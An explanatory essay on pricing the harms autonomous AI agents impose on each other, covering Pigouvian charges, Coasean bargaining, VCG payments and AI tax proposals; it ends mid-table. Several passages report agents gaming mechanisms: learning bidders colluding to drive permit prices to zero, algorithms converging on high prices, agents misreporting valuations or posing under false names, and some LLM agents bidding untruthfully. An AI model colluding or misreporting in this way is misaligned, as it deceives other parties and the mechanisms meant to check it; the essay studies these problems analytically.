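# Pricing the harms that autonomous AI agents impose on one another

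## How one agent's gain becomes another's loss

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions on its own to pursue a goal for a person or firm. Agents now write software, search the web, compare prices and buy things, often on servers, websites and markets shared with other people's agents. One agent's activity can make another's slower, more expensive or less reliable, and the first agent's owner usually pays nothing for this harm. Economists have studied the same problem among factories, farms and motorists for about a century. Their best-known remedies are to charge whoever causes the harm, or to define each party's rights and let them bargain. Courts and regulators can also order compensation afterwards or set limits beforehand. These remedies were developed for people and firms, and it is not obvious how much of them carries over to programs that learn from rewards and act faster than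 anyone can supervise.

### The basic terms

The principal is the person or firm that an agent acts for and that ultimately gains or loses. A self-interested agent pursues its principal's payoff or, if its developers trained it on a numerical reward, that reward. A program that finds its owner the cheapest flight without considering anyone else's losses is self-interested in this sense, though no greed or malice is implied. An agent can therefore do exactly what its owner wants and still harm others. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, makes the related point that fitting one agent to one user's wishes stops being a realistic goal once that agent has to deal with agents acting for other users.

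The self-interested agent is also an idealisation. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey of open questions for economists, accept that developers build these systems to optimise, much as economic theory assumes people do. But they compare the reward a designer specifies to a contract with gaps, because the designer cannot write down everything that matters. As a result, nobody can be sure what the finished agent is optimising. This is a concern for any payment scheme, because a charge changes an agent's behaviour only if the agent's goal takes the charge into account.

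An externality is an effect of one party's action on another that the acting party neither pays for nor receives payment for. A third party is any person, firm or agent affected by an interaction without taking part in it. Many stock examples in AI safety involve an externality, in which a powerful system pursuing a narrow objective wrecks something else along the way. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) describes these examples as variations on the tragedy of the commons, in which users ruin a shared resource because none of them pays for the damage.

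Social welfare is the sum of all affected parties' gains and losses. Payments between the parties cancel out. If one principal pays another $4, the first loses $4 and the second gains $4. A payment can therefore raise social welfare only by changing what somebody does. The sum also doesn't reflect who ends up richer, which people may care about a good deal.

### A shared server

Suppose agents A and B work for different firms and share a server. A can run up to three batches of queries. It runs the most useful queries first, so the batches are worth $6, $4 and $2 to A's firm. Each batch slows B down. The delay costs B's firm $1 for the first batch, $3 for the second and $5 for the third, because extra load slows a busy server more than an idle one. These costs are the marginal harm, which is the extra harm to others from one more unit of an activity.

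| Batches A runs | Last batch: worth to A | Last batch: cost to B | A's total gain | B's total loss | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 12 | 9 | 3 |

With no rule, A runs all three batches, since even the last one brings in 2. A gains 12 and B loses 9, so social welfare is 3. The best outcome is two batches, where A gains 10, B loses 4, and social welfare is 6. The third batch reduces social welfare because it gives A 2 but takes 5 from B. B still loses 4 in the best outcome, so the aim is not to eliminate all harm. Banning A's queries would bring social welfare to 0, which is worse than having no rule.

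Suppose B, which has had no decision to make so far, also runs batches on the same terms, so that each agent's queries slow the other's. If both run two, each ends up with 10 − 4 = 6. But A's third batch is worth 2 to A whatever B does. If A runs three while B stays at two, A gets 12 − 4 = 8 and B gets 10 − 9 = 1. B has the same reason to run a third, and when both do, each gets 12 − 9 = 3. Neither can do better by cutting back alone. A set of strategies is an equilibrium if no agent can gain by changing only its own, and this equilibrium gives each agent half of what it would get if both ran two. A situation in which each agent does best by acting selfishly, but all do worse than if they had cooperated, is a social dilemma.

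### Four kinds of harm

Agents harm one another in several ways, and some of these harms are much easier to quantify than others.

The server example is a case of congestion, in which A's queries take up capacity that B needs at that moment. The harm stops when the load stops. Public offices may already face congestion on a larger scale. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) gathers cases in a dataset to find out whether this is happening and how large the risk is. Agents make it easier to place demands on an office, and the office struggles to handle the extra demand. Hadfield and Koh raise a similar possibility for markets where people look for partners or jobs. Agents make searching take almost no effort, so everyone searches more, and the resulting congestion might cancel out what each searcher saved.

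Depletion occurs when an agent uses up a shared stock, as when one of ten research agents uses the whole team's monthly allowance of database searches in the first week. The loss outlasts the activity, because the other nine agents go without for three weeks even if the first never runs another search. Charging for depletion requires estimating the value of what the others would have done with the stock later, which is harder than measuring the length of a delay.

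An agent can also degrade information that others rely on, as when a seller's agent posts fake reviews and every buyer's agent then ranks products less accurately. Agents can do this without bad intent. Hadfield and Koh consider shopping agents that misjudge what their owners want. If each shopper is small and the errors are independent, they cancel out across a large market. But if the errors share a bias, such as favouring one marketplace, prices stop reflecting what people want, which harms everyone who uses those prices as a guide.

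The last kind is risk shifted to outsiders, as when an agent logs in to a shopping site through weak safeguards and exposes the site's other customers to fraud. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which presents an economic model of agents that use people's online accounts for them, includes such a cost, covering privacy leaks, fraud, system load and security holes. The cost is K = ρ₀ / (1 + ρ₁i), where ρ₀ is the risk with no precautions, i is investment on the agent's side and ρ₁ is how well that investment works. With ρ₁ set at 1, the first unit of investment halves the cost, and the second reduces it only to a third of its original level. The investor pays the full amount, but the platform and its other customers get much of the benefit, so a self-interested developer will tend to invest too little. Risks can also add up across agents. Hadfield and Koh point out that many firms may run copies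 of the same agent, which would then make mistakes at the same time.

### Why a price change usually does not count

Suppose A bids for extra server time at an auction and pushes the price up by $1. A has made B worse off, because B now pays $1 more for the same slot, but the server's owner gains that $1, so the total is unchanged. Economists call this a pecuniary effect, meaning that it works only through prices, and they usually leave it out when they add up externalities. In the earlier server example, by contrast, B's queries run slower, and nobody gains what B loses.

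The British economist Arthur Pigou addressed the same confusion in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). He argued that whatever old producers lose through lower prices, their customers gain. He was answering writers who thought that a new railway should compensate the canals whose business it took, or that towns should hold back electric lighting to protect their gas works. Making newcomers pay for such losses would only keep worse methods in use for longer.

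Accounts of agents' harms sometimes fail to separate transfers from net losses. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an agent relies on a vendor's web page and places a harmful order, which reduces a rival's revenue and, if the goods are safety-critical, increases the risk to workers. By Pigou's reasoning, the rival's lost sale is mostly someone else's gain. The added risk to workers has no offsetting gain, so it should be counted in the total harm.

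The argument needs the word "usually" because it depends on competition. Hadfield and Koh report that independent algorithms have settled on high prices together in experiments. When pricing agents do this, some buyers give up purchases worth more to them than they cost to supply, and no seller receives the value those buyers lose.

### What Pigou and Coase proposed

Pigou started from the gap between what an investment returns to the investor and what it returns to society. The gap arises when A, while doing paid work for B, incidentally harms other people who have no practical way of making A pay. Pigou's examples include a landowner whose game-keeping lets rabbits overrun the neighbour's fields, and motor cars that wear out the roads. The people harmed are outside the contract between A and B, so rewriting it will not help them. Pigou proposed that the state tax activities that do uncharged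 harm and subsidise those that do unpaid good. The British petrol duty, whose proceeds went to the roads, was a partial example. Later economists called a corrective charge set equal to marginal harm a Pigouvian tax. Pigou did not think taxes and subsidies were always enough. Where many people's interests interlock, as in the layout of a town, he wanted an authority that could set limits directly.

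Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that restraining A to protect B harms A. He therefore asked which harm is more serious, whereas economists since Pigou had asked how to restrain A. His example was a confectioner whose machinery disturbed the doctor next door. Quiet for the doctor meant fewer sweets, so somebody had to compare the two. Taxes, liability and zoning can all prevent the lesser harm and allow the greater one. Coase then argued that if there were no transaction costs, which are the costs of finding the other party, negotiating and enforcing a deal, the parties would bargain their way to the most valuable arrangement. They would do so whichever of them the law favoured, as long as it was clear who held the right to begin with. The law would determine who pays whom. Such private deals are called Coasean bargaining.

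### From forecast to deployed systems

As recently as September 2025, Hadfield and Koh described an economy of agents as something that might emerge in the coming decade. They expected agents to act as shoppers, negotiators, traders and employees, and warned that this economy lacked the institutions that support ordinary markets. A firm has to register before it can sue or be sued, but an agent has no comparable legal identity, and few legal systems hold an owner responsible for actions the owner could neither foresee nor prevent.

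Tomašev and colleagues, writing in the same month, were more worried about unplanned growth. They sort agent economies by origin (designed or emergent) and by permeability, meaning how easily events in the agent economy and the human economy affect each other. They expected that, without deliberate action, a large agent economy would emerge unplanned, with few barriers between it and the human one. Agents in it might raise their own payoffs at the group's expense, and a sudden crash among them, like the 2010 "flash crash" that automated trading helped to cause, could spread to people who had no part in it. They also thought agents could settle conflicts by paying each other. In one scenario, two personal assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date, and the one whose user minds less gives way in return for a payment.

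Agents have made large numbers of payments since then. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports figures from the analytics firm Chainalysis on x402, a protocol that lets programs pay for online services automatically. On one blockchain, Base, programs had made only about 1,500 such payments by the middle of 2025, but more than 138 million about fifteen months later. A developer gives the agent an allowance, and the agent spends it on data, computing power or help from a stronger model without needing approval for each purchase. In June 2026 Mastercard launched a service for agents to complete transactions among themselves, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Enables AI Agents to Pay Each Other* (2026). By October consumers were also buying things through personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, and a Mastercard executive told Roberts (2026), in *AI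 agents are shopping like never before*, that this was "a bit of a turning point".

Mastercard's enthusiasm is no surprise, since it sells payment services to these agents. Chainalysis counted many payments, but the amounts were small. More than 87% were for under 10 cents, and those roughly 120 million payments were worth at most about $12 million together. Payments also don't measure harm, because each one records a deal between a buyer and a seller, and an externality is an effect that the deal leaves out. The figures do show that agents already spend money on their own authority and that the machinery for moving a few cents between programs exists. Until recently, collecting a 5-cent charge for slowing down somebody else's server would have cost more than the charge brought in.

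### Where the views divide

One group of economists and computer scientists would use that machinery to charge each agent for the marginal harm it causes. They argue that A's principal already knows what a batch of queries is worth and lacks only a reason to care about the harm to B. Others would give B a right to a fast server, or A a right to run queries, and let the agents bargain. They argue that the parties know their own gains and losses better than any authority could, and that software can negotiate over sums too small to be worth a person's time. A third group would make principals pay damages after the fact or limit what agents may do. This group is concerned with harms that are hard to price, impossible to reverse, or that fall on people who are not there to bargain.

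These views differ on four questions of fact. Can anyone measure the harm that one agent does to others, when an agent's action may have half a dozen joint causes? Do agents that learn from experience respond to a charge as the theory predicts? Do agents that are free to bargain reach efficient deals, or do they stall, bluff and leave out third parties? And what happened when the operators of real markets and websites began to charge software agents for their actions?

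## The case for charging each agent for the harm it causes

Under a charge, A's firm still decides how many batches to run, but the price it faces includes B's loss. Economists who favour charging see this as its main attraction, because A's firm knows what its queries are worth and a regulator usually doesn't. The main difficulty is setting the charge at the right level.

### Pigou's rule

G(q) is A's total gain from q batches, and H(q) is the total harm to B. A planner, meaning an authority or program that sets charges for the other agents, wants the q that maximises G(q) − H(q). If q can vary smoothly, a little more activity at the best level, q̂, adds as much harm as gain, so G′(q̂) = H′(q̂). A ignores the harm to B, so under a charge of t per batch it maximises G(q) − tq and stops where G′(q) = t. If the planner sets t = H′(q̂), A therefore stops at q̂. This is Pigou's rule, which sets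 the corrective charge equal to the marginal harm at the best outcome.

In the server example, the best outcome is two batches, and the second batch costs B $3. With a charge of $3 per batch, A nets $3 on the first batch and $1 on the second. It would lose $1 on the third, so it stops at two. The planner doesn't have to set the charge exactly, because A can run only whole batches and any charge between $2 and $4 gives the same result. At $1.50, A runs all three batches, and at $4.50 it runs only one.

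A pays $6 under this charge, although its two batches cost B only $4, because the flat rate is $3 per batch and the first batch does only $1 of harm. The planner could instead charge $1 for the first batch, $3 for the second and $5 for the third. A would again stop at two, but would pay $4. The planner needs to know only B's losses to set this schedule, whereas to pick the flat rate it must already know that two batches is the best outcome, which depends on what the queries are worth to A.

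Neither version requires the planner to give the money to B. A makes the same decision whoever receives it, and compensating B for every delay would give B less reason to move its most urgent work elsewhere.

### A toll on a crowded road

The rule also works when thousands of users slow one another down and each has a negligible effect. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, works through the standard example, which goes back to Pigou. A population of drivers, with its total size set to 1, chooses between two roads. If a share x of them takes the first road, each driver on it is delayed by x. The second road always delays each driver by 1. The first road is never worse, so everybody takes it, and the total delay is 1.

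A planner would split the traffic evenly, because the total delay, x · x + (1 − x) · 1, is lowest at x = ½, where it equals 0.75. The selfish outcome therefore causes a third more delay than the best one. A toll of x on the first road would correct this. Each driver there would face x in delay and x in toll, so drivers would switch to the second road until 2x = 1. Half would then be on each road, and the total delay would fall to 0.75. This total excludes the tolls because they are only transfers.

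The toll equals x because an extra driver slightly delays each of the x drivers already on the road. *Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (2024) gives the general formula as the load on a road multiplied by the rate at which travel time rises with load. If every road has such a toll, and no toll falls as traffic grows, drivers who choose their routes selfishly will minimise total travel time.

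But no driver is better off until the planner spends the revenue. Drivers on the first road lose 0.5 to delay and 0.5 to the toll, and those on the second lose 1, so everyone loses as much as before the toll. The whole gain of 0.25 is in the toll revenue. Firms whose agents pay a corrective charge could be in the same position, which would give them a reason to oppose the charge unless they get the money back.

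The harm one user does can far exceed that user's own gain. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, describe six travellers who split evenly between two routes at a cost of 83 each. When a link is built between the routes, the first traveller to use it saves 2 but adds 28 to the combined costs of the other five. Because each traveller considers only their own cost, traffic settles at a cost of 92 each, more than before the link existed. A toll equal to the harm of 28 would have kept the first traveller off the link.

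### When a correct charge leaves agents stuck

Pigou's rule makes the best outcome an equilibrium, but there may be other equilibria. Suppose 100 agents each have one query worth $2. The first 10 queries do $1 of harm each. The next 40 do $5 each, because they overload the server. The last 50 do $1 each, because the server is already so slow that more queries hardly matter. The planner charges every agent the marginal harm at the current load.

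The best outcome is 10 queries, which are worth $20 and do $10 of harm. This is an equilibrium because an eleventh agent would be charged $5 for a query worth $2. But 100 queries is also an equilibrium. Each agent pays $1 for a query worth $2, so none has a reason to leave, even though the 100 queries are worth $200 and do $260 of harm.

Babaioff, Mundel and Nisan (2021), in *Beyond Pigouvian Taxes*, prove that the loss from such bad equilibria has no upper limit, and that no other charge based on load can guarantee a good result if the planner doesn't know how much users value the resource. They find that a constant charge, set at the geometric mean of the highest and lowest marginal harm, does less badly in the worst case. For the 100 agents that is √(5 × 1), or about $2.24, which would keep all of them off the server and leave nobody with any gain, but would still be $60 better than the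 overload.

The problem disappears if marginal harm always rises with load, as it does in the original server example. Babaioff and colleagues point out that the only equilibrium is then the best outcome. They consider always-rising marginal harm a strong assumption, since many systems saturate. *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum* (2025) reports a similar weakness where several kinds of user share a network and the planner bases its toll on current traffic. The planner then doesn't have to work out the best outcome in advance, but traffic can settle at a worse one.

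### Asking the agents what they stand to lose

So far we have assumed that the planner knows B's losses. If it doesn't, it can ask the agents, but B has a reason to exaggerate its losses and A to inflate the value of its queries. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which three economists developed between 1961 and 1973, sets payments that remove both incentives.

Each agent i reports a valuation vᵢ, which gives the worth to i of every possible outcome. The planner chooses the outcome x with the highest total reported value. Write V₋ᵢ(x) for the value of x to everyone except i, according to their reports. Agent i then makes the pivot payment

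pᵢ = max V₋ᵢ(y) − V₋ᵢ(x),

where the maximum is over all possible outcomes y. The first term is the most that the others could have had if i's interests counted for nothing. The second is what they get in the chosen outcome. The difference is the loss that i's interests impose on them.

In the server example, the planner chooses two batches. If the planner ignored A's interests, B would have an idle server and lose 0. With two batches, B loses 4, so A pays 0 − (−4) = 4. A would pay the same amount under the schedule of rising charges, but the planner has now obtained the figures from the agents themselves.

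To see why honesty is the best policy, subtract the payment from i's own value. Agent i ends up with

vᵢ(x) + V₋ᵢ(x) − max V₋ᵢ(y).

The last term depends only on what the others report, so i can't influence it. The first two terms add up to the total value of the outcome, counting i's true value and the others' reported values. Agent i therefore does best when the planner chooses the outcome with the highest total, which the planner does when i reports its true valuation. This holds even if the others lie.

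Suppose A claims that its third batch is worth $6. The planner allows three batches, and A gains $12, pays $9 and keeps $3. It would have kept $10 − $4 = $6 by telling the truth. If A understates the value of its second batch and is allowed only one, it keeps $6 − $1 = $5. Payments are essential to making honesty A's best choice. Garrido-Merchán cites Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem that, in voting without payments, any rule that can select at least three different outcomes either rewards some misreporting or lets one voter decide everything.

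The planner also has to do a lot of computing. *The Potential Welfare Gains from Curtailment Trading Under Non-Firm Interconnection* (2026) studies electricity users whose supply the grid can cut. In its account, the planner must solve N + 1 optimisations for N agents, one with everybody present and one for each agent with that agent left out. The paper uses VCG as a benchmark for judging other payment rules and doesn't recommend it for daily operation.

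### Why the victim pays as well

The same formula sets B's charge. Without B, A would run three batches and gain $12, but with B present it runs two and gains $10. B therefore pays $2, on top of the $4 it loses to delays.

Charging B seems perverse only if A is the wrongdoer and B the victim, and the formula doesn't assign those roles. It counts the batch A loses when B gets a faster server as a cost to A, just as Coase treated the doctor's wish for quiet as a cost to the confectioner. Pigou's charge falls only on A. The pivot rule charges B because B's report now affects the outcome. If B paid nothing, it could claim that a single batch would cost it $100 and get an idle server for free. Under the pivot rule, that claim would cost B $12, while an honest report costs it $6 in delays and payment combined.

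B may still not want to take part. Ng and colleagues show that nobody loses by joining a scheme with pivot payments if no valuation is negative. B's valuations are negative, because A's queries can only hurt it, and B ends up at −6. B will leave if it can move to another server without loss, but it will join if the alternative is to share a server with an unrestrained A and lose 9.

In an example from the same paper, a seller owns a good worth $5 to it, and a buyer values the good at $3. They should not trade, yet the pivot rule makes the seller pay $3 to keep what it already owns. The planner can fix this by requiring no payments when no trade occurs. But if the buyer values the good at $8, the buyer pays $5 and the seller receives $8, leaving a $3 shortfall that someone must cover. An impossibility theorem for trade between two parties generalises this problem.

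Applied to the server, the same repair would start from an idle server and require payments only if A runs something. The table compares this repair with the other schemes.

| Scheme | Batches | A ends with | B ends with | Planner ends with | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3 | 12 | −9 | 0 | 3 |
| Flat charge of $3 | 2 | 4 | −4 | 6 | 6 |
| Pivot payments | 2 | 6 | −6 | 6 | 6 |
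| Payments measured from an idle server | 2 | 6 | 6 | −6 | 6 |

All three payment schemes lead to two batches and a social welfare of 6, but they differ in who ends up with the money. To settle that, the planner has to decide what each party was originally entitled to, because measuring harm isn't enough.

### The same formula in multiagent learning

Engineers who train groups of learning agents arrived at a very similar formula while working on a different problem. Wolpert and Tumer, then at NASA, wanted to put a learning program on every router in a network. If each program minimised the delay of its own traffic, the programs caused congestion for one another. But a program rewarded for the whole network's performance could hardly detect the effect of its own choices among everyone else's.

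The "wonderful life utility", named after the Frank Capra film, gives each agent a reward equal to total welfare minus what total welfare would have been without that agent. Later researchers call it the difference reward. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) defines it more generally, comparing the agent's action with a default action instead of with the agent's absence.

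When welfare is the sum of all the agents' rewards and absence is the default, the difference reward is the agent's own reward minus its net harm to others. The proof takes a few lines. Let W be total welfare, rᵢ agent i's own reward and R₋ᵢ the sum of everyone else's rewards. With i present, W = rᵢ + R₋ᵢ. With i absent and everyone else acting as before, i's reward is 0 and the others get R₋ᵢ(absent). So

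Dᵢ = rᵢ + R₋ᵢ − R₋ᵢ(absent) = rᵢ − [R₋ᵢ(absent) − R₋ᵢ].

The bracketed term is what the other agents lose because agent i is present. On the server, A's own reward from two batches is 10 and its net harm to B is 4, so its difference reward is 6, the same amount it would have left after paying for the harm. Training an agent on its difference reward is therefore equivalent to training it on its own payoff minus a charge for the harm it causes.

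The difference reward also gives each agent the right incentive. R₋ᵢ(absent) doesn't depend on what i does, so any change in i's behaviour that raises Dᵢ raises W by the same amount. For the same reason, the choice of default doesn't affect incentives. If the default were one batch, A's difference reward would be 6 − 5 = 1, but two batches would still be its best choice. However, the subtracted part represents A's whole harm only when the default is absence.

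Garrido-Merchán describes the VCG payment and the difference reward as the same formula serving two purposes. However, they can charge an agent different amounts, because the difference reward holds the other agents' actions fixed, whereas the VCG payment lets them adjust. Suppose A and B each run two batches and slow each other down, as in the second version of the server example. If A were removed and B still ran two batches, B would be better off by the $4 of delay. If B could also adjust, it would run a third batch worth another $2. The harm in A's difference reward is therefore $4, while its VCG payment is $6. Both give A the right incentive, because A can't change either baseline.

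Difference rewards are hard to compute. Castellini and colleagues note that computing one requires either the complete reward function or a simulator that can be reset and rerun without the agent's action. Estimating harm without either is a separate problem. A company that owns all the agents can write the difference reward into their training. Nobody has the authority to do that for agents that belong to rival firms, but charging the firms produces the same rewards, provided that their agents pursue profit.

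### Agents that learn and plan ahead

A single decision about batches is a simple case. Agents that work for weeks affect one another's future options, and each plans around what it expects the others to do. Ng and colleagues extend pivot payments to this setting.

At each step of their protocol, every agent reports how much it values each possible combination of everybody's actions. The planner picks the combination with the highest total value, and the agents carry it out. Each agent then receives an observation and a reward, and makes the pivot payment for that step. Each agent tries to maximise its rewards minus its payments over time. This gives the planner more power than a toll would, because the planner chooses the actions as well as pricing them.

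It is hard to decide what an agent should report, because the value of an action today depends on what happens tomorrow. In one of the paper's examples, a factory can make one unit of a product in each of two steps, and each unit spoils unless an agent uses it at once. Three agents want one unit each and value it at 100, 80 and 60. The third arrives only for the second step. If each agent reports as if the others didn't exist, it assumes that it will get its unit eventually. All three choices for the first step then look equally good, including giving the unit to the agent that hasn't arrived. If the planner picks that one, the unit is wasted, and the agents get a total of 100 instead of 180.

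The solution is a recursive valuation, which works backwards from the end of the agent's planning horizon. Leaving out the subscript for the agent, the value of a joint action a at time t is

vₜ(a) = E[rₜ + vₜ₊₁(a′) − pₜ₊₁],

where E means the expected value, rₜ is the agent's reward now, a′ is the joint action that the planner will choose next and pₜ₊₁ is the agent's payment for it. At the last step the value is just the expected reward. In the factory, the first agent then values going first at 100. If the second agent goes first, the value is 40, because the first agent will have to pay 60 to outbid the third. If the first unit goes to waste, the value is only 20. Adding the second agent's values gives totals of 120, 120 and 20, so the planner never wastes the unit.

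Agents also have to agree on how to calculate their reports. Suppose two agents stand at the entrance to a tunnel that fits only one of them, and the treasure at the far end is worth 100 to the first and 90 to the second. If each ignores the other, they report 100 and 90, and the first enters, pays 90 and gains 10. If the first agent anticipates that payment and reports only 10 while the second still reports 90, the planner sends in the second agent, even though the first values the treasure more. The second then pays 10 and gains 80. If both anticipate the payment, they report 10 and 0, and the first agent enters again. An agent's report also depends on how far ahead it plans. If the treasure is 100 steps away and an agent plans only 50 steps ahead, it reports that entering is worth nothing.

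The guarantee of truthfulness is weaker here than in the one-off mechanism, where honesty is best whatever the others report. Ng and colleagues prove only that an agent does best by reporting its true recursive valuation if all the others report theirs truthfully too, a property economists call Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility.

The proof also assumes that every agent fully understands its environment. The paper calls these assumptions extreme. The simpler valuations it considers need less knowledge, but they either miss the best total or give agents a reason to lie. In practice agents would have to learn both the environment and the likely payments from experience, and learning agents have fallen short of the theory in experiments with charges. The planner must also be able to make agents take part. Ng and colleagues accept that their scheme would work only on platforms built for it and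 not on powerful agents operating "in the wild".

### Collusion

Pivot payments protect against a single liar, but not against several who coordinate. Suppose two agents, B and C, both suffer from A's queries, and each falsely claims that a single batch would cost it $100. The planner stops A altogether, which leaves the server idle for B and C. Neither pays for this, because the other's claim alone would have been enough to stop A.

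Learning agents may be able to lower the price they pay without communicating. Ng and colleagues simulated two refineries bidding for 15,000 pollution permits, which a planner sold in five lots under VCG rules. When the refineries bid what each lot was worth to them, they paid a total of $11.2 million, about $750 per permit. The researchers then let two agents learn how to bid by Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent estimates the value of each action from experience. Agents rewarded only for their own profit lowered the price to about $100 per permit. Agents rewarded for their joint profit lowered it to zero, although each could see only how many permits the other held.

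The collusion did less damage than the price suggests. The colluding agents earned a joint profit of $19.49 million. In the version without learning, profits and auction revenue together came to about $19.6 million, so the total value was almost the same, but the refineries kept the revenue that would have gone to the planner. The cap on permits still limited pollution. If the price had been the only limit, a price of zero would have left pollution unrestrained.

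One response to collusion is to change the payments. Ng and colleagues adapt a mechanism in which each agent's payments reflect how its reports change the others' expected payoffs. An honest agent is guaranteed a certain expected payoff whatever the others do, and these guaranteed amounts add up to the best possible total. Colluders therefore can't gain on average, because they would have to push someone outside the group below the guaranteed amount, which is impossible if the outsiders are honest. The mechanism requires a planner that knows how the environment works or can learn it.

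### One owner posing as many agents

A single owner can also collude with itself, because software agents are easy to copy and the owner can enter ten of them under different names. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* gives an example from auctions. A bidder wants two items, and the best rival offer is $5 for the pair. Under one name, the bidder would pay $5. If it uses two names and bids $4 for one item under each, it pays $1 per item, or $2 in total.

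The paper also proves that an agent gains nothing by using false names when each extra item adds less to the other participants' combined valuation than the one before. The original server example meets this condition, because the first batch that A gives up saves B $5, the second $3 and the third $1. If A poses as three agents with one batch each, its total bill for two batches rises from $4 to $6.

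If the order of the delays is reversed, so that the first batch costs B $5, the second $3 and the third $1, A can gain by splitting itself into three names. A single agent would pay $9 for all three batches. Three names that each claim a value of $100 pay only $1 each, because each pays only for the harm that it adds to the other two. Even if each batch were worth only $2 to A, it would gain $3 by splitting, while social welfare would fall by $3. Falling marginal harm therefore rewards owners for splitting themselves up, in addition to creating the bad equilibria that Babaioff and colleagues describe.

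Making an auction resistant to false names can greatly reduce the welfare it guarantees. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) cites earlier work showing that, under reasonable conditions, any such auction with m items guarantees at most 2/(m + 1) of the best possible welfare in the worst case, which is a fifth for nine items. The same paper cites results showing that ordinary VCG still achieves reasonable welfare under some conditions despite false names.

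A more promising reply is to link every agent to a verified owner and calculate one payment per owner, so that an owner gains nothing by running agents under extra names. But this requires a form of registration that most agents lack, and it fails if a firm can set up shell companies as easily as it copies software.

### Money left over, and money missing

Pivot payments on the server leave the planner with $6. Social welfare doesn't fall as long as somebody can use the money, but A and B would like it back, and the planner can't simply return it. If the planner promises to split the revenue equally, A can gain by falsely claiming that its third batch is worth $4 instead of $2. The planner still chooses two batches, but B's payment rises from $2 to $4, which raises A's share of the revenue from $3 to $4.

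*From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (2026) states the general result that no payment rule in the VCG family balances the budget. Under an alternative that economists call AGV, each agent receives the benefit its report is expected to bring the others, and the others pay for this in equal shares, so all payments sum to zero and the budget balances. AGV's guarantee is weaker, however, because honesty is an agent's best strategy only if the others are honest too.

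The planner can also run a deficit. The pivot payment as defined above is never negative, because its first term is the best that the others could do among all possible outcomes, including the chosen one. But some versions calculate that term without the agent or anything it contributes. If an agent's presence helps the others, its payment is then negative, so the planner pays the agent. The study of electricity users calculates payments this way, and warns that the scheme may run a deficit and need an outside subsidy.

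### Agents without stable preferences

All these proofs assume that an agent has one valuation to report. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) objects that the preferences of an agent built on a large language model depend on its prompt. It presents a theorem that, under any payment scheme, some prompts make at least one agent better off misreporting its valuation.

The theorem is a weaker objection to VCG than it first appears. The proof of truthfulness holds for any valuation, however odd, that stays the same between the report and the outcome. Honesty can fail only if the valuation used to judge the outcome differs from the one the agent had when it reported. The natural remedy is for the principal to set a fixed valuation that the agent only reports.

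*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found that some language models were truthful in a sealed-bid VCG auction and others weren't. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore combines the pivot payment with audits, so that an agent's credit depends on checked results as well as its own claims.

### What current tax proposals cover

Politicians have begun to propose taxes on AI, but mostly for harms other than those that agents impose on one another. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) surveys the American proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a one-time tax on large AI companies, payable in stock, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly wants technology firms to pay into a fund for workers, infrastructure and environmental repair. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax that takes account of data centres' energy use.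 Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first state tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

Faivre and Cen focus on data centres and on the payroll taxes that governments lose when AI displaces workers. They argue that a tax can redistribute gains and pay for oversight as well as correct harmful behaviour, so a proposed tax can be worthwhile even if it does not follow Pigou's rule. They also think that some harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, may be poorly suited to a tax.

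Other proposals would tax an input or an output of AI. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) lists taxes on electricity, carbon emissions and the number of computing operations, along with a "token tax" on the text that AI companies sell to users. None of these taxes depends on whether a query slows anyone down, so a token tax would cost A the same on an idle server as on a crowded one.

*Distributional AI Safety* (2025) comes closer to charging agents for what they do to one another. In its example, one agent fills a shared database with unchecked summaries and near-copies of existing entries, so every other agent gets worse search results and pays more for each search. The paper proposes a fee that rises with redundancy, so that an entry that is 95% redundant costs a lot and a new, verifiable one costs little. It also suggests tiny taxes on interactions between agents, modelled on the Tobin tax proposed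 for financial trades, but concedes that these carry risks. Unlike the database fee, a tax on every interaction would charge harmless exchanges as much as harmful ones.

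## The case for assigning rights and letting agents bargain

To set a corrective charge, a planner has to know B's losses or run a scheme that gets the agents to report them. Supporters of bargaining would have the planner only assign rights and enforce the resulting deals, leaving A and B to negotiate how many batches to run.

### Coase's argument and the theorem named after him

The main example in Coase's paper is a cattle-raiser whose animals stray into a neighbour's crops. The first steer destroys one ton a year, the second destroys two more, and the third destroys three more. A ton sells for $1. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for the damage, keeping a third steer costs $3 in compensation. If it doesn't, the farmer will offer up to $3 to have the third steer removed, and keeping the steer means giving up that money. The third steer costs its owner $3 under either rule, so the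 herd ends up the same size.

Bargaining can also change what the victim does. Suppose a farmer spends $10 to grow a crop worth $12, cattle trample $3 of it, and the cattle-raiser has to pay for the damage. The cattle-raiser would rather pay the farmer $2.50 to leave the land empty, and the farmer would accept because planting yields a profit of only $2. If they couldn't bargain, the farmer would still plant, because the cattle-raiser would have to cover the damage.

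Suppose first that A may run as many batches on the server as it likes. The third batch is worth $2 to A and costs B $5, so both gain if B pays A between $2 and $5 to drop it. They won't agree to drop the second batch, because A would want at least $4 and B would save only $3. Now suppose that B may block A's queries. A will pay up to $10 to run two batches, and B will accept anything above $4. A third batch would add $2 for A and cost B $5, so they stop at two again.

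| Who holds the right | Batches without a deal | Deal | A ends with | B ends with | Social welfare after the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
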